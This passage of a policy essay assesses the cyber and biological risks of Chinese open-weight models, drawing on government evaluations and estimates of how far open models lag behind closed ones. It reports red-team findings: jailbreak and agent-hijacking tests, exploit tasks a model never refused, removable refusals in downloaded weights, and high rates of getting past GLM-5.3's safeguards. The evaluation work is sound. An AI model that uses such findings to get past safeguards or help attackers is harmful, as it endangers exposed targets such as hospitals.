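so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, in this case from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It scales the scores so that 400 more points make the odds of success ten times as high. In an earlier test, published in May, CAISI gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

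By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On a separate score for cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, overall and on cyber tasks, but much less capable than the best closed models. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

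| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (programming) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

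GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models at answering science questions but got well under half of Mythos Preview's score at building exploits, a difference that a single ability score would hide. The exploit figure depends a little on the test set-up, since UK AISI and CAISI give GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark in their joint report on Kimi K3.

PortBench is useful because CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train on it. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. V4-Pro was about two months behind the best American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI found a gap of about eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which Chinese models look bad.

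A model that is weaker than advertised is usually less dangerous too, but we shouldn't rely on models falling short of their developers' claims, because outside testers largely confirmed Zhipu's exploit score for GLM-5.3.

### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

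GLM-5.2 was also hard to hijack. CAISI tried to take over agents running on the model through the emails, calendar entries and documents they handled, and none of 31 public attacks worked. Against attacks that CAISI's software refined over many rounds, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. This resistance to hijacking makes the model safer for an honest company to run.

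CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks with up to 300 turns each, and the model never refused any step of building an exploit. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Such safeguards mostly stop people who reveal their intent. This limitation also helps explain why Hugging Face's defenders found the model so useful and why SaferAI saw no refusals in its own hacking tests.

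People who download the model may be able to remove the refusals that CAISI saw. CAISI tested the model only by prompting it and left its trained refusals in place, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easy misuse is. A model that refused all 30 requests in the laboratory might help with all 30 after someone modified it.

The ability scores need less correction. GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit task, so removing its refusals could hardly have raised its ExploitBench score. Further training on attacks or better software around the model might have raised it.

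The scores in the table overstate how much more closed models can do for a criminal than open ones. CAISI switched off the developers' filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to find out what those models could do at their best, but a criminal can't switch them off. He has to choose between GLM-5.2 with no filters or monitoring and, say, Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's filters on and its staff watching. For some tasks, the weaker model may therefore help him more.

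### How many months behind

In July, the UK's AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks by matching each open model with a closed model of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for the latest open models, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025.

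AISI used two types of test. In the first, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for more than ten years of security experience. In the second, models attempted a long attack on a simulated company network. AISI and CAISI later used one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, to test Kimi K3.

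| Tester and measure | Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

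The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, which is reassuring because they built their tests separately. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is weaker, because AISI published results for only two recent models and the old and new ranges overlap. AISI also treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

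A lag measured in months is also hard to interpret when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind February's models, but it was far behind April's, as its exploit scores show. In July, AISI wouldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump. By the end of August, the open model GLM-5.3 largely had, at least at building exploits, coming close to Mythos Preview in Fasano and colleagues' test.

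Kimi K3 scored in between, with 32% on ExploitBench, and on average got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone first gave it access to the network and told it to attack.

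Fasano and colleagues report that a further CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular's results suggest a somewhat longer lag behind closed models on long attacks. Irregular first saw a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, according to Pogorelec, about eight months before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights.

Open models may catch up so fast because they learn from closed ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Zhipu trained it on those models' answers. This is only a suggestion, and Zhipu didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. If it's true, how far open models lag behind closed ones depends partly on how well American companies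 guard their models' outputs.

Graphistry and another security company, Semgrep, also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. This conflicts less with CAISI's lower scores than it appears to, because CAISI was testing attacks. In June, open models were closer to the frontier at defensive work than at attacks. GLM-5.3 removed much of that difference two months later.

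### What a lag does to marginal risk

Supporters of an open release can argue that a model four months behind the frontier adds little danger because closed models could already do everything it can. This is true for some attackers. A spy agency that can get accounts under false names may have been using Opus 4.6 since February, in which case GLM-5.2 gave it little new capability.

It's wrong for an attacker whom the closed developer would have refused or banned. He couldn't use Opus 4.6 freely in February, and he had to wait out the lag until June to get a model of about the same ability that nobody could take away.

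AISI treats this wait as preparation time for defenders. That time is less useful to a hospital that has no access to the best closed models or needs a year to replace an old system.

The marginal risk of one release also depends on what comes next. Roughly,

harm added ≈ extra harm per month × months until attackers would have had a similar open model anyway.

Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July. If Zhipu had kept its model private, attackers would have had a stronger model 41 days later. If Moonshot had then kept Kimi K3 private, attackers would have waited another 32 days for GLM-5.3. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its release brought the danger forward by only a few weeks.

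But if Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all held back their most cyber-capable models, the wait might have been years. Their releases aren't independent, since these companies publish partly to keep up with one another. A regulator should therefore ask what a policy of releasing such models adds, as well as what the next release adds. For a single company, the estimate for one release is still the right one to use if its rivals really would go ahead without it.

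The extra harm per month depends partly on cost. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro gets less far on each attempt, which offsets some of the savings, but an attacker scanning thousands of companies for an easy target doesn't need the best model.

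Official test results can inform a release only if they come out in time, and they often haven't. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls watching CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and says the Commerce Department then withheld the results for months. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the weights were released. The Kimi K3 assessment came out before the weights but didn't delay their release.

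### Zhipu's missing safety framework

SaferAI objected to GLM-5.2's lack of refusals and also criticized Zhipu for publishing no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. A safety framework is a developer's advance commitment on which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would worry it, and how it would respond.

I think an open-weight developer has more need than a closed one for a document that says beforehand what would make it decide against publishing a model. A closed developer that misjudges its model can add a filter a week later, but an open developer can't enforce much after release, so the decision to publish is the last one it controls.

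SaferAI's criticism still largely applies to GLM-5.3, because Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for safety tests but included neither the results nor a threshold in the model card. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu intended the new safeguards to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs and teaching. But Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. DeepSeek promised in its December policy to publish reasons for each release, which is closer to what SaferAI was asking for.

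### Attacks on record

In August 2026 the cybersecurity company Dream described an operation against Taiwan's government in which the attackers used "open-source AI agents", according to Axios. Axios doesn't name a model. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out tasks on its own, and the program can be open source even if the model is closed. The attackers may have used a Chinese open model, an American one or a closed one, so the case can't count as evidence against open weights until someone identifies the model.

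A closed model could probably have done at least some of the work. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe mentions two earlier cases that Anthropic documented, one of crime and one of espionage, in which attackers directed AI agents through much of a break-in. The attackers in both cases used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models.

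This is the best evidence so far that open models contribute to real attacks. It covers open models in general, so it doesn't show how many of the attackers used a Chinese one, though Chinese companies make many of the cheapest and most capable open models. It also shows that closed models met the needs of at least some of these attackers, who bought resold access to them. That access was easier to lose than a downloaded model, because the developer could find the account and shut it.

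Cheap models in general, several of which were available before GLM-5.3, seem a more likely cause of the rise than GLM-5.3 itself. The timing does suggest a link, since GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August and the rise began in September. But GLM-5.3's main advance was in building exploits, so if it had caused the rise, we might expect to see cleverer attacks. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

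It also looks like what Saxe predicted. He argues that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime. Criminals have many ordinary jobs to do, and a private AI agent that helps a little with each could change their business more than a model that excels at exploits. If he's right, the benchmarks that governments and companies watch most closely measure the wrong thing, and a model that scores badly on ExploitBench could still do a lot of harm.

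Anthropic could describe the attacks on its service because it could see them, but Zhipu can't see what a gang does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Closed models will therefore appear in more of the well-documented cases even if criminals prefer open ones. For the same reason, the fact that nobody has named a Chinese model in these attacks is only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use one.

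### How much open weights change for attackers

The usual reply is that attackers have other tools. They traded working malware and stolen passwords long before GLM-5.2, and the resold accounts in the NCSC's report show that they have other ways to get AI. This is a good argument that closing Chinese models wouldn't stop AI-assisted hacking, but it doesn't show that the models add nothing. An attacker who can choose between a resold account and a free download is better off than one who has only the account.

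A popular reply in early summer was that AI wrote poor exploits. This was broadly true of open models in June, when GLM-5.2 was the best of them at building exploits, but the Japanese institute's results for GLM-5.3 suggest it was no longer true by the end of August. Anyone who used this reply to justify publishing weights was relying on a limitation that the next release could remove, and the weights of the earlier models would still have been available.

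The most useful reply comes from the NCSC itself, which said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. An organisation that installs updates promptly and protects its accounts gets most of the benefit whether its attackers use GLM-5.2, Claude or no AI at all. Open models therefore seem less dangerous to well-run organisations, and governments can reduce the harm from weights that are already public.

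Many organisations aren't well run, though, and repeated attacks are more likely to get through. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt on a badly maintained network has an independent 1% chance of success. A hundred attempts would then succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still raises the chance of success, so attacks that become easier to repeat can do more harm without becoming more sophisticated. Repetition doesn't help against a network that lacks the weakness being exploited.

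The harm from open models probably falls mostly on organisations that were already exposed, such as small hospitals and local governments. They are also the least able to run a large open model for their own defence, which counts against the idea that open weights help attackers and defenders equally.

### Biological misuse

Almost everything governments have published about Chinese open models concerns hacking. AISI warns that its time lags apply only to cyber ability and should not be extended to other abilities. The joint test of Kimi K3 and CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 also covered only cyber tasks.

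CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 is the main official exception. The testers asked the model sensitive biological questions, with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. But it answered many more than the American models did, and in greater detail. As with the cyber questions, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

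Private groups have found less resistance. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request about biological weapons but complied with nearly all when FAR.AI used jailbreaks. These results don't contradict CAISI's, because the groups asked different questions. DeepSeek also found many unsafe answers when it tested R1 without the model's external controls, but its overall figures combine weapons with much milder subjects.

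None of this shows that the answers would help anybody make a weapon. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, and CAISI says the test doesn't measure accuracy. A detailed but wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might waste an attacker's time. Even a correct answer may only repeat a textbook, and making a pathogen takes materials and practical skill that a model's text can't supply.

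The science scores are still a reason for concern. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and only about five points behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, a gap that could be chance. These benchmarks cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and they don't test laboratory work. But the scores suggest that open models are much closer to the best closed models in scientific knowledge than in building exploits. If so, GLM-5.2 and an American model differ in biological risk mainly because of what the American model refuses to say, and users can remove refusals from a model they have downloaded.

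The replies that work for hacking are also weaker for biological misuse. A hospital can protect itself against most AI-assisted cyberattacks by installing software updates, but there is no equivalent protection against a new virus. It also matters less that most attackers have other tools, because one successful attacker might be enough. The NCSC could watch cyberattacks rise over a few months and then warn people, but by the time cases of a disease rose, people would already have been harmed. The evidence therefore has to come from tests before release. In a useful test, the model's refusals would be removed, and biologists would judge whether its answers are correct and whether they would help a novice.
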